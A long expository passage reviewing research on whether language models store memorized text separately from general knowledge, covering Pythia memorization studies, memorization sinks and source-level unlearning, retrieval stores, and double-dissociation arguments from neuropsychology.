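Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, added new passages to the training of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the training data and saved copies of each model from many points in training. They continued training from one saved copy twice, once with the original data and once with the new passages mixed in, so that differences between the two resulting models came from the passages. The passages were 256 tokens long and came from web pages newer than Pythia's data. The researchers also made a scrambled version of each passage, with the same tokens in random order.

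With one exception, the models memorized longer stretches of the original passages than of the scrambled ones. This is evidence against the idea that a model stores each text under an unusual string of tokens, because scrambled passages consist almost entirely of such strings and should then be easier to memorize. Models that predict ordinary text better also memorized more. Copies saved later in training memorized more than earlier copies, and a model with 2.8 billion weights memorized more after 20 exposures than one with 160 million did after 40.

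Not every token of a recited passage depends on recognising the passage. Huang and colleagues gave a model the opening of a memorised passage and replaced its internal activity at one position with activity from an unrelated text. This swap should change any token that the model retrieves by recognising the opening. Some tokens did change, but others stayed the same, apparently because the model produced them through ordinary prediction. The first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* contains both kinds of token.

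Huang and colleagues also doubt that models of this size memorize passages word for word from a single exposure. They examined the apparently rare passages that a model with 6.9 billion weights could recite. About 54% were filled-in templates, and 21% were variants of other text, such as versions with different spacing or punctuation. Another 17% followed a pattern such as a numbered sequence, and 8% combined frequent phrases. In some cases, the model could already produce the passage before it was trained on it. Potts has since called such cases "memorization illusions", and recommends treating memorization as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no test counts a near match the same as no match.

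A passage memorized from one exposure would be hard to find this way, so Huang and colleagues also tested single exposures directly. When they inserted a new passage once, in a batch of 128 texts, the same model reproduced at most about 12 tokens of it, and about five if it was scrambled. Pythia's ordinary batches hold 1,024 texts, which dilutes a single exposure much further.

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) divides the passages that Pythia models reproduce into three groups. In the paper's terms, a model recites a passage if the training data contains at least six copies of it, reconstructs one that follows a repeating or counting pattern, and recollects anything else. The paper likens recollection to a person's episodic memory of a single encounter. Recitation accounts for most of the memorized passages at every model size. But recollection grows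 fastest, from 4.49% of the total in a model with 70 million weights to 11.34% in one with 12 billion, while reconstruction barely grows.

That growth fits the separate-storage view, since larger models seem to hold more text that no simple pattern can supply. However, the recollection category includes whatever the other two definitions exclude. Much of the recollected code follows templates that Prashanth and colleagues' rules don't cover, and the recollected prose is often legal or liturgical text, which circulates in many slightly different versions. A passage with a single exact copy in the data may therefore have many near-duplicates, and according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, a model can piece together a memory from these.

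The factors that predict memorization differ between the groups. Rare tokens hinder recollection, while recitation depends more on how predictable the opening is to the model. Separate statistical models for the three groups also predict memorization more accurately than one model for all of them. These results may point to more than one mechanism, although a single mechanism working on different kinds of text could also produce them.

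Defenders of separate storage can accept nearly all of this, because their claim concerns only what remains after counterfactual memorization subtracts what a model would have predicted anyway. A better predictor also has less left to store. Suppose that before training, a model's loss is 3 per token on an ordinary passage and 9 on a scrambled one. Over 32 tokens, the total loss to eliminate is 96 for the ordinary passage and 288 for the scrambled one, so the scrambled passage would take up three times as much room in a separate store too. The models also memorized scrambled text to some extent. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned a general way of storing arbitrary strings, perhaps from web addresses or the digits of pi, which seems similar to a separate store.

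### Removing stories and random strings

A more direct test is to switch off the weights behind a recitation. If those weights do nothing else, everything else should stay intact. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained a model with about 344 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English. The model saw 20,000 stories once and another 100 stories 128 times each. In a second version, the repeated items were 100 stories with strings of random tokens attached, which researchers often use to test memorization.

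Ghosal and colleagues tried two ways of finding the neurons responsible. Pruning trains a mask over the neurons to learn which of them the memorized text depends on. Integrated gradients scores each neuron by how much it contributes to predicting that text. They then switched off the highest-scoring neurons in each layer and measured how much the loss rose on the memorized text, as intended, and on new stories, where a rise counted as damage. Integrated gradients removed the random strings very effectively but worked poorly on the repeated stories. Pruning had some effect on both. With either method, removing the stories did more damage than removing the strings.

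Random strings have little in common with stories, so the model could presumably memorize them in neurons it otherwise hardly used. The repeated stories resemble everything else it learned. During training, the loss on the repeated stories fell along with the loss on new stories, with no separate phase of memorization.

Ghosal and colleagues support this with a theorem about a much simpler network, whose output is W·x. Here x is a list of numbers describing a text, and the matrix W is the product of two layers of weights. They assume that x has a meaningful part, which is enough to predict all the other texts, and an identifying part, in which the repeated text overlaps with none of them. They prove that training does not lead the network to memorize the repeated text through the identifying part alone, although that solution exists and would let a developer later delete the memorized text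 without affecting the rest.

The argument relies on a bias towards small weights. The loss is the squared error, and training follows gradient flow, an idealised version with infinitely small steps. From a suitable starting point, such a network settles on the solution whose W has the smallest sum of squared entries, ‖W‖². Let W\* be that solution when the repeated text is absent, k the number of independent directions it uses, σ_i their strengths, and Δ the correction to the output that memorizing the text requires. Storing the correction in the identifying part gives

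‖W‖² = ‖W\*‖² + ‖Δ‖².

Spreading it over the k existing directions and one new one gives at most

‖W\*‖² + 2 · Σσ_i · ‖Δ‖/(k + 1) + ‖Δ‖²/(k + 1).

With four directions of strength 0.1 and a correction of size 2, the two figures are 4.04 and 1.16, so training should tend to spread the correction. The proof also assumes that every σ_i is below 1/(2k), that the correction is larger than 1, and that the correction changes the output in a way W\* never does.

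The proof seems to have a gap. It assumes that the spread-out solution still fits all the other texts exactly. But an exact fit determines what the network does in every input direction those texts span, and W\* uses only those directions, so putting part of the correction in them would spoil the fit. The experiments are therefore better evidence of entanglement than the theorem.

Defenders of separate storage can also answer the experiments. Removing the random strings did little damage, so at least some memorized text is separable. The model was small and its stories were simple. Both methods switch off whole neurons, but a model can keep two functions separate in different combinations of the same neurons. The curvature edit works on such combinations, and it stopped most recitation of natural text with a modest rise in loss. A model trained with the 100 repeated stories also predicted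 new stories better than one trained without the repeats, so the repeats taught it something general. Some of the damage may be the loss of that general knowledge, which a thorough removal of the stories would erase wherever the model stored it.

### Wrong answers that depend on right ones

*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) made memorization easy to recognise by teaching small models some wrong answers, which they could produce only by memorizing them. One model learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 problems, 5% of which had a sum that was wrong in every digit. The other learned facts about invented people, such as that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen. It then trained on two-step questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with 5% of the answers wrong. To answer new questions, both models had to work them out.

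Both models learned to apply the general method and to recall memorized answers, and they learned the general method first. By step 4,000, the addition model correctly answered nearly all the problems that had wrong sums in the training data, although it had never seen the correct sums. After about step 5,000, it began to give the memorized wrong sums instead, but it still computed the correct ones internally. Du and colleagues decoded each layer's activity as if that layer were the last. In the second-to-last layer, they found the correct first digit for about 50% of these problems and the memorized one for about 10%. In the final layer, the figures were roughly 0% and 100%.

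To see how much machinery the two abilities share, they looked for circuits. A circuit is a set of connections between a model's components that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on a task. Du and colleagues estimated how much the output would change if a given connection carried activity from a different question, and built circuits from the connections that mattered most. They scored each circuit by its faithfulness:

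faithfulness = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_corrupt) / (ℓ_clean − ℓ_corrupt).

Each ℓ is the score the model gives to the expected answer. The clean score comes from the ordinary model, the corrupt score from a run with activity from a different question, and the patched score from a run in which only the circuit keeps its proper activity. If these are 10, 2 and 9.2, the circuit is 90% faithful. The researchers extracted circuits for new questions and for memorized wrong answers at four faithfulness levels between 90% and 99%, then compared them connection by connection. The circuits overlapped heavily, and the circuit for new questions was often a subset of the circuit for memorized wrong answers.

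Some overlap is inevitable, because both tasks start from the same digits or names and a small model has few routes from input to output. Du and colleagues therefore tested whether recall depends on the steps used to work out new answers. A model that has memorized a wrong answer to the question about Adam could give it without working out that Adam's mentor is Drew. They erased the mentor's identity from the model's activity by removing the directions from which a probe could read it. The model became less likely to answer new questions correctly, as expected, and, to a lesser extent, less likely to give its memorized wrong answers.

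The addition model stored memorized answers as exceptions within existing neurons. One neuron was strongly active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The model had memorized the wrong answer 6108 for 3536 + 4028, and on that problem the neuron's activity fell from 2.07 to 0.18, which helped suppress the correct answer, 7564.

Defenders of separate storage can also point to an experiment on the same model. Du and colleagues replaced the activity of its higher feed-forward layers with activity from a copy saved before it had memorized anything. Recall of the wrong answers dropped sharply, and accuracy on new sums returned to 100%. The model seems to need its general method to recall the wrong answers, but it can apply the method without them. This would help a developer who wants to delete recall and keep knowledge. But the technique requires a copy saved after the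 model learned the rule and before it memorized the wrong answers, and ordinary language-model training may have no such moment.

### Memorizing while grammar is still forming

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) followed memorized passages through the training of six Pythia models. They took 32 recited and 32 recollected passages, and matched each group with control passages that had a similar number of copies but that the finished model couldn't reproduce. In Pythia-1B, which has a billion weights, the loss on recited passages separated from the controls after about 256 steps and the loss on recollected passages after about 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model predicted more than 80% of the memorized tokens correctly, almost double the figure for the controls.

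Pythia's grammar was still developing over the same period. Its score on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair, levelled off somewhere between steps 5,000 and 10,000. Eichin and colleagues write in one place that memorization happens "during or even before" basic generalisation and in another that the two happen in parallel, which is the safer description.

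To explain why the model memorizes some passages and not others, they split up the change in loss that each part of an update causes. For a passage x and an update u,

change in loss = −‖Φ(x)‖ · ‖u‖ · cos(Φ(x), u),

where Φ(x) is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged over the path of the whole update. Its length is the sensitivity, or how strongly the loss on x reacts to movement of the weights. The length of u is the size of the update. The cosine is the alignment, which is 1 if the update moves the weights in the best direction for predicting x, zero if it moves them at right angles to that, and negative if it makes x harder to predict. With a sensitivity of 2, an update of size 0.01 and an alignment of 0.3, the loss on x falls by 0.006.

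Eichin and colleagues simulated an exposure to each passage at many points in training. Sensitivity and update size followed similar trends in all groups, but alignment differed. The alignment between a passage and the update from seeing it was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited text, about 0.25 for recollected text and about 0.18 for the controls. From about step 256 onwards, updates from the rest of the training data increasingly worked against the recited passages, so the model kept partly forgetting them and needed the extra copies to restore them. For recollected passages, the alignment with other updates stayed close to zero.

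Recited text interferes with the rest of what the model learns, as the shared-mechanism view predicts. But the other half of this result favours separate storage. Text that appeared at most five times in training, the group most like episodic memory, lies in directions that other training barely disturbs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the alignment was also close to zero for the controls, which the model never memorized. In a network with a billion weights, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly at right angles. A lack of interference can help explain why a rare memory lasts, but it doesn't show that the model stores such memories in a dedicated region.

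Defenders of separation can also cite an experiment by Eichin and colleagues, who ranked Pythia-1B's weights, excluding its input and output embeddings, by how much each had helped to lower the loss on the 64 memorized passages. Setting about two in every 100,000 to zero was enough to stop the model from reproducing any of the passages exactly, and it raised the loss on the controls by less than 0.1. In models up to that size, switching off a single attention head could largely stop exact reproduction, but no single head had this effect in larger models. However, the researchers chose and tested the weights using the same 64 passages, and one wrong token counted as a failure to reproduce a passage. The result shows that these memories are easy to break, but not that the weights have no other use, and Eichin and colleagues say that the effects on other predictions remain unclear.

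The order of learning was different in a study of artificial languages. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, used a vocabulary of 60 words in six classes of ten. Each sentence had one word from every class in a fixed order, except that one class could come either first or last. A model that guesses among all the words needs 6·log₂60, or about 35.4 bits, to specify a sentence, while one that has mastered the grammar but memorized no particular sentences needs log₂(2·10⁶), or about 20.9 bits. If the average for training sentences falls below 20.9 bits, the model must have memorized something about them. Early in training, the averages for seen and unseen sentences approached 20.9 bits together. The larger models fell below 20.9 bits on seen sentences only later, while unseen sentences came to require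 more bits.

A grammar this simple is much quicker to learn than English, which may explain why the model learned it first. The order doesn't show whether grammar and memories share weights, because a model could learn two things at once in different weights, or at different times in the same weights. The effect of memorization on the grammar is more informative. In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model until memorization had destroyed its map of the word classes. Given an invented word placed at the centre of a class on that map, the model no longer predicted the class that should come next. If the memories had gone into spare weights, the map should have survived. Defenders of separation can fairly object that this took up to 500,000 training steps on about 8,000 five-word sequences, and that most of a language model's training data is repeated far less often.

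### Rules and facts in one network

If memorization and knowledge compete for the same weights, it is puzzling that large models are good at both. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, work out mathematically when one network can manage it. Each training example in their model is a list x of d random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. For most examples the label follows a hidden rule w\*,

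y = sign(w\*·x / √d),

but for a fraction ε of them it is the result of a coin toss. The coin tosses stand for facts that no rule could predict. The network must apply the rule to new examples and also reproduce the coin-toss labels from its training data.

A linear classifier cannot do both well. As its weights approach w\*, its accuracy on the coin tosses approaches 50%. Farné and colleagues then analyse kernel regression, which behaves like an extremely wide network with a fixed, random first layer. It labels an input by comparing it with every training example, and for their purposes the comparison can take the form

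K(ρ) = μ₁²·ρ + μ⋆²·ρ².

Here ρ is the similarity of two inputs, which is about 1 for an input compared with itself and roughly 1/√d in size for two unrelated ones. With d = 10,000, unrelated inputs have a ρ of around 0.01 and a ρ² of around 0.0001. The second term therefore almost vanishes unless the same input appears again, so it is useful for storing individual facts. The first term is large enough for thousands of examples to add up to a rule.

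How well the network does both depends on the balance between the two terms. For squared-error loss, the best ratio is

μ₁/μ⋆ = (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)^(−1/2),

or about 1.03 when a tenth of the labels are coin tosses. At that ratio, the network memorizes every fact without losing any accuracy on the rule compared with other kernels of this type. In one case that Farné and colleagues work out, it gets 20.8% of new examples wrong, against 20.1% for the best possible predictor.

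Deeper networks can learn features that let them generalize and memorize at the same time. Farné and colleagues trained image classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs and to memorize random labels for 1,228 photographs of cars. They then refitted the last layer of each network with different settings. In a four-layer network, the setting that did best on new cats and dogs still gave every car its training label. With random, untrained features, the best setting for cats and dogs gave many of the cars the wrong label.

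This theory can support either side. Every trained weight in the kernel model multiplies both terms, so no subset of the weights stores only the facts. Yet the terms are distinct parts of the calculation, and subtracting the second would weaken recall of the facts while hardly affecting the rule. Whether the two abilities share a mechanism therefore depends on whether "mechanism" means the weights or the parts of the calculation they perform. Ghosal and colleagues' removal methods could detect only a separation between neurons, so they would have missed a separation between terms.

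A model that does both may still learn the rule more slowly. The best possible predictor's error on the rule falls in inverse proportion to the number of training examples, so 100 times the data leaves a hundredth of the error. With squared-error loss, the same increase leaves the kernel methods with a tenth of their error. Farné and colleagues describe a method that reaches the faster rate, but it learns only the rule and cannot memorize the facts. They leave open whether any network can do both at that rate.

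## The case that the two separate only when training is designed for it

Ordinary training does not specifically push a network to store memorized text separately from general knowledge, because the loss measures only how well the network predicts a text, not where it stores it. Ghosal and colleagues conclude from their removal experiments that developers should decide in advance where a model will store memorized text, instead of searching for it afterwards. Other researchers propose keeping records of particular texts outside the weights.

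### Forcing repeated text into its own neurons

The obvious design is gradient masking. Ghosal and colleagues divided the neurons in every feed-forward block into a general group and a memorization group. Repeated stories updated only the memorization neurons, and all other stories updated only the general neurons. Both groups contributed to every prediction during training. Afterward, the researchers switched off the memorization neurons.

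The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one and ended with a clearly higher loss on new stories, even with all its neurons on. Its general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories, though these contain as much English as any others. Switching off the memorization neurons raised the loss on new stories further, and the increase was larger the longer the model had trained.

The damage is surprising because the general neurons had never learned from the repeated stories. Ghosal and colleagues attribute it to co-adaptation. Suppose the correct output for some text is 5, and the memorization neurons contribute 1 because the text resembles one they have stored. The general neurons then learn to supply the remaining 4, so removing the memorization neurons leaves an output of 4 instead of 5. The memorization neurons had presumably also learned some general English from the repeated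 stories, and the model would lose that too.

For a simplified linear network, Ghosal and colleagues derive a minimum for the gap between the network with its memorization neurons removed and one that never saw the repeated text. After N further updates with learning rate γ, the gap is at least

N · γ · (1 − γ)^N · c² · ‖x‖,

where x is the input and c is the smallest similarity between any two training texts. They say this predicts that co-adaptation increases with training. But the expression peaks at about N = 1/γ, or 100 updates if γ is 0.01, and then shrinks towards zero. The experiment is better evidence than the formula that the problem keeps growing.

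### How memorization sinks work

Memorization sinks let every text train the general neurons, and rely on forgetting to clear out what is specific to one text. The procedure has five steps:

1. Each training text gets an identifier. In the larger experiments this is a hash, a number computed from the text's tokens, so identical texts get the same one.
2. Each feed-forward block has shared neurons, which are active for every text, and a pool of sink neurons. In the small test model, 30% of the neurons were sinks.
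3. The identifier determines which sinks switch on for a text. The best setting switched on 30% of the pool, and a repeated text switches on the same sinks each time.
4. All the active neurons learn from the text in the usual way.
5. After training, the developers switch off the whole pool.

The small model had 4,096 neurons in each block. About 1,230 of these were sinks, and about 370 of the sinks were active for any one text. Texts can share sinks because only the combination has to be distinctive.

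Suppose the model trains on 100 other texts between two exposures to the same story. All 100 change the shared neurons and partly overwrite what was specific to the story, but only about 30 change any given sink, so the sinks retain more of the story. At the next exposure, the model already predicts the story fairly well, so the loss is low and the shared neurons learn little from it. Other texts gradually erase what these neurons had stored of the story, while grammar survives because nearly every text reinforces it. Co-adaptation is also less of a problem, since the shared neurons cannot come to depend on a sink that is off most of the time.

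Ghosal and colleagues first tried this on the children's stories from their removal experiments. With the sinks off, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model, and better than one trained without the repeats. Its loss on the repeated stories was about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them, whereas an ordinary model's loss was close to zero. The loss with the sinks off was still rising late in training, which fits the idea that the shared neurons memorize a text at first and then lose it.

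They then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on 1 billion and 2 billion tokens of mostly web text, with a small set of repeated stories mixed in. After ordinary training, the loss on repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on new ones. Switching off the sinks closed more than half of that gap. The loss on new stories stayed close to its level after ordinary training and was no higher than when the model saw each story only once.

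That could still leave a lot of memorization. If the loss is 2 per token on new stories and 0.01 on repeated ones, closing half the gap raises the loss on repeated stories to about 1. The model would still give correct tokens about 2.7 times as much probability, on average, in a repeated story as in a new one. Ghosal and colleagues did not test whether a determined attacker could extract the stories.

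The method depends on consistent identifiers. In the small model, the researchers sometimes gave a repeated story a wrong identifier at random. The sinks still worked with up to about 10% of identifiers wrong, but isolated memorized text much less well at 50%. They also worked poorly when each text switched on 70% of the pool, presumably because other texts then overwrote the sinks too often.

### A removable part for each source

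Switching off the whole pool removes the recall of every text at once. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) adapted the method so that developers can remove one source and keep the rest. They trained a model with a billion weights on Wikipedia and treated each of about six million articles as a separate source. Each block had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and 100 of the sinks switched on for each article. Two articles therefore had one or two sinks per block in common, on average. To make the model forget an article, the researchers switched on the sinks of the most similar article instead of the article's own.

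They tested this with fill-in-the-blank questions and compared the results with a model retrained without the target articles. The model lost facts it could have learned only from the removed article. It kept facts that appeared in several articles and facts that the retrained model could infer from elsewhere. Two standard unlearning methods, which train a finished model to make a text less likely, degraded recall of related facts about as fast as recall of the target facts. The design had little effect on general ability. Its model averaged 56.0% on four benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

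This is the best evidence that a model can be built to separate what it learned from one text from what it learned from many. But this does not separate episodic from semantic memory. The questions used paraphrased answers, so the sinks hold knowledge that the model can use in new wordings as well as exact text. Like the dependence test, the sinks do not distinguish a rare fact that only one article contains from the article's exact wording, so both mostly disappear together. The model also does not gain source memory, because the researchers supply the identifier.

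### Keeping episodes outside the weights

A different design keeps general knowledge in the weights and the training texts in a store that the model can consult. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that this allows a model to use an experience in ways that its training never required. They take the term "latent learning" from experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed in a maze, but ran straight to the food when they returned hungry.

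A model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer "Who did Plato teach?" from its weights. If the sentence is in its context window, it can also answer "Who taught Aristotle?" But Lampinen and colleagues predict that it will generally fail to answer this reversed question from its weights alone, even if it has learned to reverse other relations. More generally, they claim that a model trained on a text together with one task will store in its weights what it needs for that task, but often not what it would need for a different task on the same text.

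The experiments used small models trained from scratch. One task had 20,000 facts about invented entities, such as "dax are fiercer than fep", along with all but 200 of their reversals ("fep are meeker than dax"). Another had 4,096 codes, each with a key that replaced 40 symbols with others. Training included every full key, but for some codes, certain symbols were never used in an encoded message. The ordinary model could recite a key from memory, and could encode these symbols when the key was in its context. It scored close to zero when it had to encode them without the key in context, and also on the missing reversals.

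In the retrieval condition, the researchers put at least one relevant training document and some irrelevant ones in the context window during both training and testing. The model then did very well on both tasks. Irrelevant documents alone did not help, and neither did giving the ordinary model much larger batches of training data.

Retrieval worked well only if the model had learned to use it. An eighth of the reversal training examples had shown a fact and its reversal together. When Lampinen and colleagues left those examples out, the score with retrieval was about 12% on missing reversals and about 6% on a similar version of the code task. An episodic store of this kind adds to the general knowledge in the weights but cannot work without it.

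Retrieval helped less in more realistic tasks. In a maze with 20 objects, agents practised finding 15 and only passed the other five along the way. Retrieval helped them find those five, but they still did much worse than on the objects they had practised. On a set of facts about categories, where similar things had similar properties, the ordinary model answered many reversed questions correctly by association. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge stored in weights can therefore be used in some ways that training did not require. Developers can also add reversed versions of facts to the training data, but they have to guess which uses will matter.

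A larger limitation is that the researchers chose the relevant document themselves, which removes the difficult step of finding it among millions.

### Retrieval and rare words

If episodes compensate for weak general knowledge, retrieval should help most with rare words. A nearest-neighbour language model offers a way to test this with an automatic search. It stores the model's internal activity at every position in a collection of text, along with the token that came next. When it makes a prediction, it finds the k stored positions most similar to the current one and combines their next tokens with the ordinary prediction:

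p = λ · p_neighbours + (1 − λ) · p_model.

λ is often 0.25. If the ordinary model gives a rare word a probability of 0.02 and none of the neighbours is followed by that word, the combined probability falls to 0.015.

In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) found that retrieving nearest neighbours from a store lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.30 to 15.68, but the improvement came from common tokens. For tokens that appeared fewer than about 100,000 times in the store, the neighbours gave worse predictions than the model alone. Most of the rare tokens the model needed to predict were missing from the neighbours it retrieved.

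Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, asked instead whether retrieval helps models judge the grammar of sentences that contain rare words. They took pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from BLiMP and two similar tests. The table shows the share of correct answers for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights).

| Type of sentence | Common words, no retrieval | Common words, retrieval | Rare words, no retrieval | Rare words, retrieval |
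|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 96% | 95% | 71% | 83% |
| Wh-questions | 93% | 93% | 69% | 74% |
| Relative clauses | 89% | 95% | 41% | 70% |

Retrieval narrowed the gap between rare and common words for all three types but did not close it. A smaller model, trained on 50 million words of the kind children hear, gained 14 percentage points on rare words. Its change on common words, −1.3 points, was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two studies are compatible, because retrieval could help a model prefer the grammatical sentence without making the rare word itself easier to predict.

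The details cast doubt on whether this is episodic memory. Retrieving sentences with similar meanings mostly did not help, and sometimes did harm. To help, the retrieved sentences had to have the same grammatical structure. Retrieving sixteen neighbours also worked better than retrieving one for rare words in every condition. A system that benefits from combining 16 similar sentences seems to be generalizing afresh from examples more than recalling one occasion.

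### Dated facts in the weights

The designs so far don't record when a model learned something. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *Engram Injection*, tried to store dated facts in weights, so that a model could answer according to the time of the question. If a user preferred Boston and later switched to Seattle, the model should answer "Boston" for times before the switch and "Seattle" for times after. They kept a model's three billion weights fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on such facts. At test time, the model received only the question, the current time encoded as a list of numbers, and a tag that was the same for every question.

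In an early test, the adapter recalled 92 out of 100 facts. The main test used 62 pairs of questions, one from before an update and one from after. The relevant fact was always seven days old, an age the researchers had excluded from training. Two versions of the adapter each answered 0 pairs correctly. Without an adapter, the same model answered 59 pairs correctly when its prompt contained the dated history, and all 62 when it received four retrieved records.

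This comparison favours the external records because the researchers first deleted every record dated after the time in question, so the latest remaining record about a preference was always the right one. Still, that advantage does not easily explain a score of zero. In earlier tests at times the adapter had trained on, it gave the old value a higher probability in 99% of cases before an update and the new value a higher probability in about 95% of cases after it, though a tag indicating the order of the facts may have helped. The adapter seems to have learned which answer to prefer at particular times, but not a rule it could apply at other times.

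A system that gave each version of a fact its own removable set of weights chose the correct fact and version for only 22% of questions, and it did no better with the correct time than with shuffled times. These results suggest that adding a time signal is not enough to give a model source memory. But they come from invented facts and a single excluded age, so they don't show that dated memory in weights is impossible.

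### Identifiers, near-duplicates and cost

Sinks need an identifier for every text before training begins. Hashing billions of documents takes little compute, but a hash matches only exact copies, so changing one comma switches on a different set of sinks. Huang and colleagues found that some of the text that models recite exists in slightly different versions. The shared neurons are active for every version, so the wording the versions have in common would probably build up there. The share of inconsistent identifiers among copies of a popular web text could easily exceed the 10% that the small model tolerated.

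Treating each website or article as a source creates a different difficulty, because training would treat the wording of a private letter copied by 50 websites as shared knowledge, just like a fact that 50 websites report. The fact should survive the removal of one website, but the letter should disappear completely. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to define sources and how to handle removal requests that don't match the sources chosen before training.

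Grouping documents by topic is easier at web scale. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) sorted 3.2 billion documents into nested clusters of similar content and gave each cluster its own block of weights. For each text, the model combines a core that is always active with the few blocks that match the text. The core learns common knowledge and the blocks learn rarer facts, for the same reason that sinks retain individual texts. On tests of specific knowledge, a core with 160 million weights scored 40.3% with its matching blocks and 35.7% with a general-purpose block of the same size.

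Near-duplicates should mostly fall into the same cluster, which avoids the problem with hashes. But the smallest clusters in the main experiments contain about 780,000 documents on average, so they are too large to use for deleting a single letter. They are better suited to removing a whole subject, which is also the aim of methods that isolate hazardous topics during training. When the researchers disabled the best-matching sixteenth of the blocks, a larger model's accuracy on the atomic numbers of elements fell from 70% to 20%.

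The extra computation is modest. Training the smallest core with its 4.6 billion additional weights took less than 1.7 times the computation of training the core alone, and running the largest model took less than 10% longer. A bigger drawback is that developers have to choose the design before training. Pouransari and colleagues added blocks to finished models, but this does not move existing knowledge out of the original weights. Llama 3.2 1B gave the right atomic number 96.6% of the time both with and without the added blocks. It is also unknown whether the separation between sources would last through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

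### Whether designed separation says anything about ordinary models

Models with sinks show that a trained network can predict English well without most of its memory of particular texts. They do not show that ordinary models mix this memory with general knowledge. The main evidence for mixing is that ordinary models got worse when Ghosal and colleagues removed memorized stories from them, but their own gradient masking experiment weakens this evidence. In that experiment, only repeated stories trained the memorization neurons, yet removing those neurons still made the model worse at new stories. Damage after a removal can therefore come from co-adaptation, even when the same neurons did not store both kinds of content.

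The claim that separation happens only by design is also too strong. Eichin and colleagues' edit to Pythia and the curvature edit to OLMo-2 both suppressed recitation in models that were not specially trained to separate it from general knowledge, although both edits have the limits described earlier.

Developers can also change how much a model memorizes without reserving part of the model for it. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) blended the usual loss with a version computed from sharpened predictions. Across six model architectures, increasing the share of the sharpened version raised accuracy on training examples, while accuracy on new examples stayed stable. Memorization can apparently vary a good deal with little effect on general ability, whether or not the two share weights.

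The way sinks work suggests a position between the three views, in which ordinary training may already separate recall from general knowledge weakly, and sinks strengthen and label that separation. Even in an ordinary network, other texts should interfere less with weights that few texts use, so material specific to one text may tend to collect there. This would fit the finding that OLMo-2 depends on rarely used directions to recite. One could test the idea by checking whether, in an ordinary model, the neurons active for the fewest texts hold more of what it memorized than equally large groups of neurons active for more texts.

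## Whether a model can lose one and keep the other

K.C. lost his episodic memory but kept his general knowledge, and the curvature edit stopped most of OLMo-2's recitation but left most of its knowledge intact. Neuropsychologists call this one-way loss a single dissociation, and it may only show that one ability is more fragile than the other. For example, a person with a mild concussion might fail a chess problem but still be able to tie their shoes, which wouldn't show that the brain has a separate system for each task.

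### What losses in both directions show

A double dissociation, in which two patients have opposite losses, is better evidence for two systems. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) gives an example from reading research. The patient K.T. could read all regular words and made-up words but only 47% of irregular words such as "pint", which break the usual rules of pronunciation. W.B. could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. The fragility of one ability can't explain both patients, because each read well the kind of word that the other read poorly.

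*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof of this. Suppose scores on tasks C and D both depend on a single quantity p, and neither score ever falls when p rises. If patient 1 does worse than patient 2 on task C, patient 1 must have less of p. If patient 1 also does better on task D, patient 1 must have more of p. Both cannot be true, so no such single quantity can explain the scores.

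The proof requires each patient to score higher than the other on one task, and a weaker pattern is easy to mistake for this. Suppose patient A scores 80% on task C and 60% on task D, while patient B scores 20% and 40%. A scores higher on both tasks, so B may simply have more of the same damage, even though each patient does best on a different task. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact.

Even the strong pattern can be misleading when both abilities come from one network, because a network's state can vary in more than one way. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that Plaut trained in 1995 to map the spellings of words to their meanings. Damage to its feed-forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to its recurrent connections mainly impaired concrete words. The network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word, but it relied more on the recurrent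 connections for concrete words, which had more semantic features. Bullinaria thinks the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call the two sets of connections "modules".

How often a network sees an item also affects how easily damage removes it. Bullinaria trained a small network on regular items, which followed a consistent rule, and irregular items, which did not. When both kinds appeared equally often, the network learned the regular items first and lost them last when he damaged it. When irregular items appeared 20 times as often as regular ones, the order reversed. Bullinaria concludes that frequent irregular items and rare regular ones can show a strong double dissociation in a network with no separate modules. A passage repeated many times in a language model's training data is somewhat like a frequent irregular item, and a fact the model could partly infer from others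 is more like a rare regular one.

Chance can also produce opposite losses. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single mechanism whose apparent double dissociations are the extremes of a normal distribution. If a researcher randomly damages such a network a thousand times, most of the damage will hurt both abilities about equally, but a few cases will mainly hurt one ability and a few will mainly hurt the other. Bullinaria found that very small networks are especially prone to this because a single unit can greatly affect the output. Opposite losses in a language model would therefore be good evidence for two systems only if researchers chose the damage in advance and controlled for frequency.

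### Recitation without usable knowledge
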